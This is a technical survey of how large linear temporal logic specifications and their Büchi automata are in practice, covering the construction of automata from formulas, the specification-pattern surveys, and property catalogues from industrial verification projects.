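# How large temporal specifications and their Büchi automata are in practice

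## How a temporal formula becomes an automaton, and why it can be exponentially larger

Model checking is an automated way to decide whether a system with finitely many states meets a requirement. A program called a model checker covers every possible execution and either confirms the requirement or returns an execution that violates it. Engineers use model checking on communication protocols, circuit designs and concurrent programs, where a person checking by hand easily overlooks an order of events that causes a failure. They write the requirement in a formal language, very often linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

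LTL model checking takes time proportional to the number of states in the system and, in the worst case, exponential in the length of the formula. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued that the formulas people write are too short and too well behaved for the exponential growth to matter. Testing this claim about actual specifications requires some knowledge of where the exponential growth comes from.

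### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of states. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements such as "process 1 is printing" that are true or false in a single state. Boolean connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for implies) combine them, and temporal operators relate one position in the sequence to later ones:

- X φ ("next") holds at position i if φ holds at position i + 1.
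- φ U ψ ("until") holds at position i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ: φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ: φ holds now and at every later position.

Three requirements on a shared printer illustrate the notation. "Two processes never print at the same time" becomes G ¬(c1 ∧ c2), where c1 and c2 mean that process 1 and process 2, respectively, are printing. "Every request is eventually answered" becomes G(p → F q), where p is a request and q is an answer. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* gives a stricter version, G(request → (request U grant)), which requires a request to stay up until the grant arrives.

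The printing rule is a safety property, which means that any execution that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, here at the moment when both processes print. Only an infinite execution can violate the response requirement G(p → F q), because however long a request has waited, the answer may still come at the next step. A checker therefore needs a way to accept or reject infinite sequences.

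### Büchi automata

A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states, one initial and some accepting, and transitions between them. Each transition is labeled with a letter, which assigns true or false to every atomic proposition. The automaton reads an execution letter by letter, and a run is the sequence of states it passes through. A run is accepting if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that a state can have several transitions on the same letter. It accepts an execution if at least one of its runs on that execution is accepting.

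Some conditions are easier to express with more than one acceptance mark. Suppose a means "process 1 takes a step" and b means "process 2 takes a step". The fairness condition GF a ∧ GF b requires both processes to step infinitely often. A generalised Büchi automaton can have several marks and accepts a run only if the run meets each of them infinitely often. With the marks on transitions, a single state is enough. Every transition loops back to it, carrying the first mark if a holds and the second if b holds. An ordinary Büchi automaton has only one mark and needs three states to keep track of which process must step next. Duret-Lutz (2017) notes in *Contributions to LTL and ω-Automata for Model Checking* that converting a generalised automaton with s states and m marks to an ordinary one yields at most (m + 1) · s states, so this last step enlarges the automaton much less than earlier steps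 can.

### The model-checking procedure

Given a system and a formula φ, automata-based model checking proceeds as follows.

1. Negate the formula. The result, ¬φ, describes the forbidden executions.
2. Translate ¬φ into a Büchi automaton.
3. Build the product of the system and the automaton. A product state is a pair of a system state and an automaton state, and the two components move together.
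4. Search the product for an accepting cycle: a reachable loop that passes through an accepting state. Such a loop is a forbidden execution that the system can perform. If there is none, the system satisfies φ.

Negating φ before translating it takes much less work than translating φ and then complementing the automaton. Negation adds one symbol to the formula, while complementing a Büchi automaton with m states takes 2^O(m log m) states, according to Vardi.

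The response requirement G(p → F q) shows the procedure in full. Its negation is F(p ∧ G ¬q): at some point a request occurs, and from that point on no answer ever comes. The expansion laws for F and G turn this into an automaton. F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ, since φ holds now or the obligation passes to the next position, and G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ X G φ. Applied here they give

F(p ∧ G ¬q) ≡ (p ∧ ¬q ∧ X G ¬q) ∨ X F(p ∧ G ¬q).

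State 0 has the whole formula as its obligation. By the right-hand side, there are two ways to meet it. Either the current letter has p true and q false and G ¬q remains, or the letter is arbitrary and the whole formula remains. The first leads to state 1, whose obligation is G ¬q, and the second returns to state 0. Since G ¬q is equivalent to ¬q ∧ X G ¬q, the automaton stays in state 1 on any letter where q is false. No further obligation appears, so the construction stops at two states.

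State 0 is initial and not accepting. It has a loop on every letter and an arrow to state 1 on letters with p and without q. State 1 is accepting and has a loop on letters without q. It has no move on letters with q, so reading one ends the run. State 0 records only that the run has not yet picked out an unanswered request, while state 1 records that it has and that no answer has come since. The choice of when to leave state 0 is nondeterministic, which matters in uses that require a deterministic automaton. Vardi draws a similar automaton, also with two states, for FG p ("from some point on, always p").

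For example, a small server might have three states: idle, waiting (where p holds) and serving (where q holds). From idle it can stay idle or go to waiting, from waiting it can stay or go to serving, and from serving it returns to idle. The product has at most 3 × 2 = 6 states, five of them reachable. One of these, (waiting, 1), has a loop to itself because the server may stay in waiting forever. State 1 is accepting, so the loop is an accepting cycle, and the model checker returns the execution "idle, waiting, waiting, …" as a counterexample. If the designer removes the server's loop at waiting, every run that enters state 1 reaches q at the next step and cannot continue. No accepting cycle remains, so the requirement holds.

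Designers often prefer to keep the loop and assume fairness instead. Sherman and Pnueli (1990) do this in *Model Checking for Linear Temporal Logic* for Peterson's algorithm, a classic protocol that lets two processes share a resource. The algorithm fails the response requirement if one process may stop running, so they check "if every process keeps taking steps, then every request is answered". Adding an assumption to the formula like this is one ordinary way a short requirement grows.

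### Where the exponential comes from

Each state in the worked example carried a single obligation, so the example does not show how an automaton can become exponentially larger than its formula. In general, a state must carry a set of obligations. The automaton for the response formula before negation, G(p → F q), has two states. One holds only the obligation G(p → F q). The other also holds F q, the obligation that an answer must still come, and the automaton enters it when it reads a request without an answer. Further requests do not create more states, since a set contains F q at most once. The accepting state is the one without F q, so the automaton rejects a run that postpones the answer forever.

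*LTL translation improvements in Spot 1.0* (Duret-Lutz, 2014) describes a translator that works on this principle. Spot is a library of model-checking algorithms. Its translator labels each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied and gives each promise its own acceptance mark.

A formula of size n has at most n subformulas, and a set of n things has 2^n subsets. If the obligations can be open or closed independently of one another, the automaton may need a state for a large share of those subsets. Vardi derives the bound in two stages. He first builds an alternating automaton, a machine that can follow several continuations at once and require all of them to accept. It has one state for each subformula and each negated subformula, or O(n) in total. All of the exponential growth comes from the second stage, where he simulates this machine with an ordinary Büchi automaton whose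 states are pairs of sets of alternating states. The second set in each pair is used to check that every branch keeps visiting accepting states. With m alternating states there are 2^m · 2^m such pairs, which is 2^O(n) because m is O(n).

The search for an accepting cycle takes time linear in the size of the product, so the whole check takes time at most (system states) × 2^O(n), ignoring the number of transitions per state. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen also attribute the exponential factor to the construction of the automaton for ¬φ. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this factor for every formula, because LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PSPACE-complete problem.

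The formula F(p ∧ G ¬q) has six subformulas, so counting subsets gives a bound of 2^6 = 64 states, but its automaton has only two. For a system with a million states, the product therefore has at most 2 million states instead of 64 million. A formula of size 30 that needed 2^30 states would multiply the size of the system by about a billion, and no search would finish. The bound is only an upper limit. How close a formula comes to it depends on how many unmet obligations the automaton must track at once, and some formulas do require exponentially many states.

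Small constant factors matter as well. Duret-Lutz combined a random system of 100 states with both automata for the fairness condition GF a ∧ GF b. The product had 100 states with the one-state generalised automaton and 284 with the three-state Büchi automaton, close to the maximum of 300. Model checkers usually build the product only as the search needs it, but they must store the product states they have visited, and they tend to run out of memory before they run out of time.

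### Four measures of size

Published figures on "size" refer to different things, and a comparison that mixes them can be wrong by a large factor.

Formula size here means the number of operators and proposition occurrences. G(p → F q) has size 5 because it has three operators and two propositions. An automaton's size is usually measured by its number of states, which is also the factor that multiplies the system's size in the product. The arrows between states can be counted as transitions or as edges. With k atomic propositions there are 2^k letters, and each letter needs its own transition. Tools group all transitions between the same two states into one edge labeled with a Boolean formula. An edge labeled "true" stands for four transitions over two propositions and 1,024 over ten.

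| Formula | Formula size | States | Edges | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(p ∧ G ¬q) | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| G(p → F q) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| GF a ∧ GF b | 7 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The edge and transition counts in the last row come from Duret-Lutz and are for the ordinary Büchi automaton; the other counts follow from the automata described above. The number of transitions can thus grow exponentially with the number of propositions while the numbers of states and edges stay small. In a 2014 article on Spot, Duret-Lutz remarks that real-world formulas usually have few enough propositions for a translator to go through all the letters without a noticeable delay.

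Formula size can understate how complex a requirement is, because one atomic proposition can stand for a long test. Sherman and Pnueli encode the position of each process in Peterson's algorithm with two bits, and a process is using the shared resource when both of its bits are true. Their mutual-exclusion requirement therefore mentions four propositions and has size 9. If the engineer defines c1 and c2 as names for "both bits are true", the same requirement is G ¬(c1 ∧ c2), of size 5. The automaton for the negation has two states either way, though the number of letters falls from 16 to 4. The test behind c1 could also be a thousand lines of code. The model checker would have to evaluate it at the states of the system, which may be slow, but its length would not add to the exponent in the bound on the automaton's size.

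### The claim that the exponential does not matter

The claim that the worst case is rare in practice goes back to Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli's *Checking that Finite State Concurrent Programs Satisfy Their Linear Specification* (1985), which separated the effects of system size and formula length on running time. Its algorithm takes time proportional to |M| · 2^|p|, where |M| is the size of the system and |p| the length of the formula. As Sherman and Pnueli summarise the argument, the property is usually small and the worst case rarely happens, so the algorithm is "practically efficient". In *From States to Transitions* (2002), a paper on a translator for NASA's Java PathFinder model checker, Giannakopoulou and Lerda wrote that the worst case "does not tend to occur for formulae of practical interest". They gave no data or citation for this, and still worked on making automata smaller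 because memory is a major concern in model checking.

Sherman and Pnueli checked safety and liveness (the requirement that something good eventually happens) on two mutual-exclusion algorithms with four processes each. On the simpler algorithm, the product had 1,189 nodes for safety and 2,566 for liveness, and the checks took 5.6 and 8.8 seconds on a workstation of the time. On the more complicated one, it had 3,429 and 7,541 nodes, and the checks took 50 and 70 seconds. Moving from safety to liveness slightly more than doubled the size of the product, which is far from exponential growth.

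They also ran an alternative method that writes the algorithm into the formula, and there the liveness check on the simpler algorithm took 79 seconds with four processes, 582 with five and 8,125 with six. Some of that growth comes from the system's own state space, which expands with every added process. The experiment supports the view that a few short properties take little computation to check. It covers two algorithms and a handful of properties chosen by the researchers, one of whom had co-authored the original claim, so it provides little evidence about what other people write.

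Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, asked why LTL model checkers work in practice. They considered a common explanation, that practical formulas have low temporal height. Temporal height is the depth to which temporal operators are nested, so G(p → F q) has height 2. They observed that the height in applications is often at most 2, or 3 when fairness is involved, even in large specifications.

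Demri and Schnoebelen then proved that model checking remains PSPACE-complete for formulas of height 2 with the until operator, and also for formulas with only two propositions and unlimited nesting. The complexity falls sharply if both the height and the number of propositions are fixed, and it falls somewhat, to NP-complete, for formulas of fixed height that use only F and X. But they conclude that their results give no formal justification for the supposed simplicity of practical cases, since low nesting alone does not explain it.

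The 1985 argument therefore makes two empirical claims, that specifications are short and that the worst case is rare, and each needs separate evidence. The first can be checked against collections of requirements from real projects, provided propositions are counted consistently. Checking the second requires running translators on those same formulas and counting states, because length is a poor guide to automaton size. A long formula can have a tiny automaton, and a fairly short one can have a huge automaton. Strong confirmation would be a large and varied set of industrial formulas whose automata have at most a few dozen states, with no steep rise among the longest formulas.

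Requirements that engineers wrote for a real purpose would refute the claim if their automata had many thousands of states or if good translators could not handle them. Formulas that theorists construct to reach the bound count against the claim only if similar formulas occur in practice. Even if single formulas have small automata, a tool could still need a large one, because it may have to handle all the requirements on a system as one conjunction or may need a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger again. Published collections probably underrepresent formulas with large automata, since an engineer is likely to split, simplify or leave out a requirement that the tool cannot handle.

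## What surveys of specification patterns found

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications written for model checkers and related tools, and sorted them by form. They knew of no other such study. They believed that engineers avoided verification tools mainly because the notations were unfamiliar, and they suspected that most requirements follow a few templates, which an expert could translate once for everybody. They did not measure the length of formulas, but each template has a fixed translation into LTL, so the frequency of the templates gives an estimate of how long the specifications were.

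### Patterns and scopes

A specification pattern is a template for a common kind of requirement, with its translations into LTL and other formal languages. The user picks a pattern and replaces its placeholders, such as P and S, with statements about the system at hand. The 1999 collection has eight patterns:

- Absence: P never holds.
- Universality: P always holds.
- Existence: P holds at some point.
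- Bounded existence: P occurs exactly, at least or at most a given number of times.
- Precedence: P occurs only if S has occurred before it.
- Response: S follows every occurrence of P.
- Precedence chain and response chain: the same two relations between sequences of events instead of single events.

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the execution in which it must hold. The scope can be global (the whole execution), before R, after Q, between Q and R, or after Q until R. The last two differ only when R never comes after Q. In that case, "between Q and R" imposes no requirement, while "after Q until R" requires the pattern to hold for the rest of the execution. An interval includes the state in which it starts and excludes the state in which it ends.

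For the shared printer in the previous section, "no process prints between when the printer is switched off and when it is switched on again" is an absence requirement with the scope "between Q and R". "Every request is eventually answered" is a response requirement with global scope.

### How long the templates are

The scope has a large effect on length. Three templates from Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the project's online list of translations, illustrate this:

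- Response, global: G(P → F S). It has three operators and two proposition occurrences, so its size is 5.
- Absence between Q and R: G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)). It has eight operators and five proposition occurrences, so its size is 13.
- Response between Q and R: G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → ((P → (¬R U (S ∧ ¬R))) U R)). It has twelve operators and eight proposition occurrences, so its size is 20.

In both "between" templates, the part before the main arrow marks the start of an interval, where Q holds, R does not hold yet, and R will come. The absence template then excludes P until R arrives. The response template requires an S after each P in the interval and before the interval ends. Limiting the response requirement to an interval quadruples its size, from 5 to 20, with the closing event R appearing five times.

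Counting lengthens a formula further. Dwyer and colleagues open their paper with this requirement on an elevator: between the time someone calls it to a floor and the time it opens its doors there, it may arrive at that floor at most twice. Write c for "someone calls the elevator to this floor", a for "the elevator is at this floor" and o for "the doors are open at this floor". The LTL formula is

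G((c ∧ F o) → ((¬a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨ ((a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨ ((¬a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨ ((a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨ (¬a U o)))))))))).

LTL has no operator for "at most twice", so the formula has to list every stage: the elevator is away, then at the floor, then away, then at the floor again, then away. At each stage the doors may open and end the sequence. The formula has 24 operators and 16 occurrences of just three propositions, for a size of 40. Each further permitted arrival adds two stages and 15 symbols, so a limit of ten arrivals gives a formula of size 160. The temporal operators are nested six deep, compared with the two or three levels that Demri and Schnoebelen observed in applications.

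The elevator formula is an instance of bounded existence between Q and R. No LTL template in the online list is longer if the "weak until" operator W counts as one symbol. W works like "until" but doesn't require the awaited event to occur. An automaton for the negated formula only has to track which stage the elevator has reached, so its number of states grows linearly with the limit, not exponentially.

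### How the survey was done

Dwyer and colleagues collected specifications from at least 35 sources. They took examples from 34 published papers, wrote to researchers who had built or used verification tools, posted requests to mailing lists and newsgroups, and added student projects from two offerings of Dwyer's graduate course. The specifications concerned hardware and communication protocols, user interfaces, control systems, avionics, operating systems, databases and other kinds of software. Many were in languages other than LTL, such as CTL, a temporal logic whose operators AG and AF express requirements on all executions.

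For each specification, the surveyors recorded the requirement in prose where available, the formula, the source and the application domain. A sample entry in Specification Patterns' *Survey of Property Specifications* requires that whenever someone presses the button on a landing, the lift eventually stands at that landing with open doors. The entry lists this as a response requirement with global scope.

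The researchers assigned patterns and scopes by hand. In most cases the formula was simply a template with its placeholders filled in. They also counted a specification as a match in these cases:

- The formula was logically equivalent to a filled-in template. For example, ¬F P is equivalent to G ¬P, the template for global absence.
- A temporal formula stood where the template has a simple condition. Thirteen specifications of the form AG(AF P), "infinitely often P", counted as universality for this reason.
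- The formula was a variant of a pattern. The most common variants were 41 response requirements that forbid some event between P and S, and 8 that require S at the very next step.
- The formula was clearly wrong, but the intended requirement was clear and fitted a pattern. About ten of the collected specifications contained such errors.

These rules are generous because they count the 49 response variants as matches. Those variants were new to the researchers, who added them to their collection after seeing the data. Counting them as misses would lower the share of matches from 92% to 83%.

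### Results

| Pattern | Global | Before | After | Between | After–until | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 241 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 245 |
| Universality | 110 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 119 |
| Absence | 41 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 9 | 85 |
| Existence | 12 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Precedence | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Response chain | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Bounded existence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
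| Precedence chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All matches | 438 | 8 | 25 | 29 | 11 | 511 |
| No match | | | | | | 44 |

Of the 555 specifications, 511 (92%) matched a pattern. Response accounted for 44% of the sample, and response, universality and absence together accounted for 81%. The scope was global in 438 specifications, or 79% of the sample and 86% of those that matched. The response template for "between Q and R", which has size 20, matched none of the specifications. The elevator requirement's combination of pattern and scope occurred once.

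The global versions of response, universality and absence cover 392 specifications, or 71% of the sample. Their templates have sizes 5, 2 and 3, respectively. If each of the 511 specifications that match a pattern were exactly as long as its basic template, the median size would be 5. About 85% would have size 5 or less, and all but a few would have size 13 or less.

Actual formulas are somewhat longer than this. *Property Specification Pattern Notes*, a guide on the project's website, allows a placeholder to stand for a description more complex than a single proposition. In the landing-button requirement, S stands for "the lift is at floor i and its door is open", which raises the size from 5 to 7 unless the engineer gives the whole condition one name. The 41 response requirements with a forbidden event also need another proposition and a few more symbols. Neither adjustment takes a typical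 formula far beyond size 10.

Some entries represent a family of formulas. The landing-button entry covers one requirement per floor, and an entry about server registration applies to every server in the model. A model checker can verify these requirements one at a time, which keeps each formula short. A single formula combining them would have a length proportional to the number of floors or servers.

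*Specifying Temporal Patterns* (2001), a documentation page for a specification language that offers the patterns in structured English, reports much the same results as the 1999 survey. Of over 600 specifications, more than 94% matched a pattern. Universality and response accounted for over 70%, compared with 66% in the 1999 survey.

### How much the survey proves

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, who conducted the survey, and their collaborators and students wrote 304 of its 555 specifications. This probably did not make the sample look simpler. Response, universality and absence were the three most common patterns, in that order, both in their specifications and in the 251 written by others. Among the specifications that matched a pattern, 81% of theirs had global scope, compared with 92% of the others'. They also wrote more of the specifications that fitted no pattern.

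The choice of sources is a more serious weakness. Examples in papers tend to be short and easy to follow. In spring 1998, the project asked people to contribute requirements that existing tools might be able to verify, so anyone whose requirement the tools had failed to handle had little reason to reply. The specifications also came in batches, about 16 per source on average. Formulas from the same paper or project tend to resemble each other, so the 555 specifications carry less information than 555 independent examples would. The researchers called the survey "certainly not exhaustive" and expected the types of specifications to change as the technology spread.

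The survey also contains evidence that the available tools influence what people write. The group that developed the patterns wrote 304 specifications, 165 before developing them and 139 afterwards. Non-global scopes rose from 5% of the earlier specifications to 33% of the later ones, and chain patterns appeared only in the later ones. About 18% of the earlier specifications fitted no pattern, while every later one fitted a pattern.

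The comparison was not controlled, since the later specifications may have concerned different systems and the people who wrote them knew the patterns unusually well. The direction of the change is still plausible, because filling in a pattern's four blanks is easy, while few people would write the 20-symbol formula for "response between Q and R" correctly by hand. The short formulas of the 1990s may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of writing long ones. Better specification tools could make typical formulas longer, although two thirds of the later specifications still had global scope.

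The largest gap is the 44 specifications without a match, whose lengths Dwyer and colleagues did not report. They may well include some of the longest formulas, since the patterns cover the simplest and most common forms, but a short formula can also be too unusual to fit a template. These 8% matter more in practice than the median does, because a project with fifty short requirements and one whose automaton exhausts the computer's memory still cannot check that one.

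The survey is thus good evidence that most specifications in the research literature of the 1990s were short. It provides much less evidence about the longest formulas, and no direct evidence about automata, because it did not include translating the 555 specifications and counting states.

### Later catalogues of patterns

Later researchers extended the patterns to requirements with time limits and probabilities. Konrad and Cheng (2005) derived real-time patterns from the timing requirements of several industrial embedded systems. Grunske (2008), in *Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties*, derived probabilistic patterns from 152 properties in academic examples and 48 from real avionic, defence and automotive systems. Because each catalogue was built from its own sample, a high share of matches within that sample would not independently test the patterns. Dwyer and colleagues,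 by contrast, had published a first version of their patterns before they did their survey.

*Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns* (Autili et al., 2015) combined the existing catalogues and added 40 new or extended patterns, bringing the total to 58, compared with eight in 1999. Part of this growth came from a systematic search for gaps, so the total does not show how often people need the new patterns.

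Time limits can make plain LTL formulas long because LTL can express them only by counting steps. *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL* (Vogel, Carwehl and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network of medical sensors that must detect an emergency within 250 milliseconds of a sensor reporting a high risk. If each step of the model lasts one millisecond, the LTL version is G(P → (S ∨ X(S ∨ X(S ∨ …)))), with 250 nested X operators and a size of 754. A real-time logic can express the limit as a number, which gives the short formula AG(P → AF[0,250] S), but the model checker still has to keep track of the time.

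Formulas can also be short because engineers have put the complexity elsewhere. UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for real-time systems, accepts only a few simple forms of temporal formula. Vogel and colleagues counted 185 combinations of pattern and scope in the non-probabilistic part of the 58-pattern catalogue and found that UPPAAL can express four of them directly. For the others, an engineer builds an observer, a small automaton that runs alongside the system and enters an error state if a violation occurs. The formula then only has to state that the observer never reaches the error state. Most of the specification is therefore in the observers, and measuring only the formulas in a UPPAAL project would miss it. Vogel and colleagues generate these observers automatically from the patterns, and used them to reproduce the published verification results for three systems, two of them with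 industrial applications.

Two studies compared research patterns with requirements from companies. *Specification patterns from research to industry* (Bianculli, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) compared almost ten years of published case studies on service-based applications, which combine several web services into one program, with a large body of specifications that a bank had written over a similar period. It concluded that research at the time did not fully meet some of the industry's needs, particularly in specification languages. This gives some support to the concern that published examples differ from industrial ones, which make up most of the evidence missing from the 1999 survey.

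The other comparison used requirements written without a verification tool in mind. *Pattern-based Specification and Formal Analysis of Embedded Systems Requirements and Behavioral Models* (Filipovikj, 2017) describes a test of Konrad and Cheng's catalogue at the truck manufacturer Scania. The researchers extracted 100 prose requirements from four typical documents supplied by Scania engineers. They could express 70 with a pattern. Another 24 described data or system configuration and contained no behaviour to verify, and the remaining 6 did not fit a pattern. Patterns therefore covered 92% of the 76 requirements about behaviour, the same share as in 1999.

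Seven patterns were enough for all 70 requirements at Scania. Precedence, which had made up only 5% of the 1999 sample, was the most common with 25 requirements, followed by universality with 16 and response with 11. Eight requirements needed a precedence chain, whose global template has size 16. The researchers chose the patterns themselves and found it hard to confirm that the results captured what the engineers had meant. They attributed the six failures mainly to high complexity, ambiguity and missing information, so here too some of the most complex requirements had no formula.

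There appears to be no replication of the general 1999 survey from 2025 or 2026.

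## Property catalogues from industrial projects and tool benchmarks

The 1999 survey recorded the form of 555 specifications but not their length. Some later projects printed their formulas in full but did not publish formula sizes. The figures here are counts of the operators and propositions in those formulas rather than estimates from templates. A comparison such as "counter ≥ 2" counts as one atomic proposition.

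### What assertion languages add to length

Chip designers usually write formal requirements as assertions in one of two standard languages, PSL (Property Specification Language) or SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA). Both combine temporal operators like those of LTL with regular expressions, which describe sequences of clock cycles.

The SVA assertion `req |-> ##[1:8] ack` requires an acknowledgement between one and eight cycles after each request. In LTL, each cycle must be written out, as in G(req → X(ack ∨ X(ack ∨ …))), which has eight X operators and a size of 26. Raising the limit to 100 cycles adds two characters to the assertion but increases the size of the LTL formula to 302. The automaton for the negated requirement picks out one request and counts the cycles after it, which takes n + 2 states for a limit of n. The number of states is linear in the limit and in the length of the LTL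 formula, but exponential in the number of digits in the limit, so a seven-digit limit of a million cycles requires about a million states.

Repetition has a similar effect. The expression `a ##1 b[*3] ##1 c` means that a holds in one cycle, b in each of the next three, and c in the cycle after that. In LTL this is a ∧ X(b ∧ X(b ∧ X(b ∧ X c))), which has size 13. Regular expressions can also express requirements that no LTL formula can, such as "p holds in every second cycle" with no restriction on the cycles in between. Counting the symbols in a file of assertions would therefore understate how much the assertions require.

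### The Liberouter properties

The Liberouter project, which built a hardware-accelerated card for routing network traffic, wrote its requirements in LTL. Holeček, Kratochvíla and colleagues (2004) printed the properties for five components of the design in *Verification Results in Liberouter Project*. They took the properties from the designers' descriptions, the documentation and their own reading of the source code.

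If formulas that differ only in a signal name count once, there are 19 properties with a median size of 10. A simple one, G ¬(w ∧ r), has size 5 and requires that a write signal w and a read signal r are never active together. The model checker confirmed it in 0.62 seconds. The longest property has size 35 and requires that none of 16 write signals is active while a particular mode signal is. (The printed formula forbids only the case in which all 17 signals are active at once, but the correct version has the same size.) This property is long because it involves many signals. It has only one temporal operator, and the automaton for its negation has two states.

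The number of formulas grew much faster than their size. Six requirements on one queue became 44 formulas. One of them, which required every bit of a 16-bit register to keep changing, became 32 formulas of size 4 or 5, two for each bit. Holeček and colleagues split it mainly to save memory, since a single conjunction would have had size 175. They checked another requirement for only one of 16 possible addresses because the other cases looked similar.

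The tool could not check two short properties, of sizes 6 and 9. Both have the form "always", so the automaton for the negation again has two states. The state space exceeded the tool's 4 GB memory limit in every simplification the team tried. The tool also ran out of memory on a redesigned version of the queue, until the team shrank the queue from 16 entries to 4. All these failures came from the size of the design, so a shorter formula would not have helped.

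Holeček and colleagues found that memory use depended more on the formula than on the amount of source code or the number of registers. They attributed this to the cone of influence, the part of the design that can affect the signals in the formula. A model checker can ignore the rest of the design, so adding one signal to the formula can greatly increase how much it has to check, even if the automaton stays the same size.

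### Assumptions longer than the properties

A component can usually meet its requirements only if its inputs behave sensibly, so the Liberouter team also wrote assumptions about the inputs. The longest single formula they printed, of size 48, is one of these assumptions. It requires that once an address has changed, it does not change again until a particular signal arrives. LTL has no operator for "changes", so the formula has to compare each of the four address bits with its next value, and it contains all four comparisons twice.

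One property of the packet processor needed 40 assumptions. The property itself, GF(c₀ ∨ … ∨ c₇), says that an eight-bit loop counter is nonzero infinitely often, and has size 17. The model checker kept finding counterexamples until the team assumed, among other things, that the loop instruction keeps arriving and that the instruction input changes only on a tick of the clock. The last assumption takes 36 formulas, one for each input bit b:

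G((X clk → clk) → (b ↔ X b)).

Each has size 10. As a single implication, the 40 assumptions and the property have size 448.

These 36 formulas are a case of exponential growth from a real project. An automaton that enforces all of them must remember the last value of every bit to compare it with the next one, so it needs at least 2³⁶ states, or about 69 billion. A translator that lists states one by one could not build it.

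The Liberouter team avoided the problem by using a symbolic model checker, Cadence SMV, which describes sets of states with Boolean formulas instead of listing them. *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, by Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues, presents a symbolic construction that adds one Boolean variable for each subformula that starts with X or is an "until", so the 36 assumptions would add 73 variables. An engineer could also write the same restriction into the model, whose states already contain the input bits. The requirement itself has a small automaton, and the growth comes from describing the environment in LTL.

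For the statistics unit, the team first tried to describe a neighbouring component with assumptions, but the set became too large and complex and turned out to be wrong. They replaced it with a small hand-written model of the component. They also wrote the relation between two clock speeds as model code, because it seemed too hard to express as a formula. After this, the main property of the unit had size 16 and needed only two short assumptions. The formula was short partly because the team had put the difficult conditions into the model, as with the UPPAAL observers in the previous section.

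### The Lockheed Martin problems in FRET

Lockheed Martin published ten problems in 2016 to test verification tools on software typical of flight control, including an autopilot, an airspeed monitor and a small neural network. Each problem comes with requirements in plain English. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, rewrote these in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates such sentences into temporal logic. The formulas use operators that refer to the past. H ("historically") means "at every step so far", and Y ("yesterday") means "at the previous step".

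The researchers captured 69 of the 74 requirements, or 93%. Two of the other five were too unclear to interpret, one was trivial, one concerned something outside the model, and one had a condition that must persist for ten seconds, which FRET could not yet express. FRET offered 112 templates at the time, and seven were enough. The plainest, "the component shall always satisfy R", accounted for 75% of the formalisations. It becomes H R, which has size 2 plus whatever R adds. For example, the autopilot must go from its transition state to its nominal state when the system is supported and the sensor data are good:

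H((state = transition ∧ good ∧ supported) → new state = nominal).

This formula has size 8. Durations were rare. Only the neural network's requirements used the template "for N seconds", and at most three of those four did. One limits the network's error for 200 seconds. FRET writes this as one operator with a number attached, and the verification code uses a counter. Writing it in plain LTL, with one step per second, would take about 600 symbols.

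Six of the seven templates have sizes from 2 to 16, and the seventh has size 176. It covers requirements of the form "while the system is in mode m, once p becomes true, q must hold until the mode ends", and the researchers needed it for two autopilot requirements. Most of its length is repetition, since one block of 31 symbols occurs four times. With operators that look forward in time, the same requirement is

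G((m ∧ p) → (q W ¬m)),

where W is the "weak until" operator. This has size 9, and the automaton for its negation has three states. A survey that counted the symbols in FRET's output would record an extremely long specification where an engineer had asked for something simple.

Formula length also depends on how the wording of a requirement is interpreted. One autopilot requirement sets a reference value if the aircraft is rolling by more than 30 degrees when the "roll hold" mode starts. Mavridou and colleagues needed three attempts to capture it, with formulas of size 14, 6 and 12, because the first two turned out to mean something else.

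Formula length did not determine which checks succeeded. The researchers ran 64 requirements through Kind 2, a model checker that handles arithmetic. It proved 23, refuted 23 and left 18 undecided. All 18 undecided requirements come from four problems with difficult numerical computations, and none of these problems uses a template longer than 16 symbols. The researchers could not check even the simplest formulas on the complete autopilot, but they could check formulas built from the 176-symbol template on a single part of it.

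### The Bosch requirements

Lockheed Martin wrote its requirements with verification tools in mind. In *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, Post, Menzel and Podelski (2011) instead used ordinary working documents from five Bosch automotive projects, including an engine controller and a driver-assistance system. They asked the engineers for a representative document from each project and picked a chapter at random from those that described behaviour. This gave 289 statements, or 245 after they removed headings, duplicates and statements that were not requirements on behaviour. A requirements engineer tried to express each of these with Konrad and Cheng's patterns.

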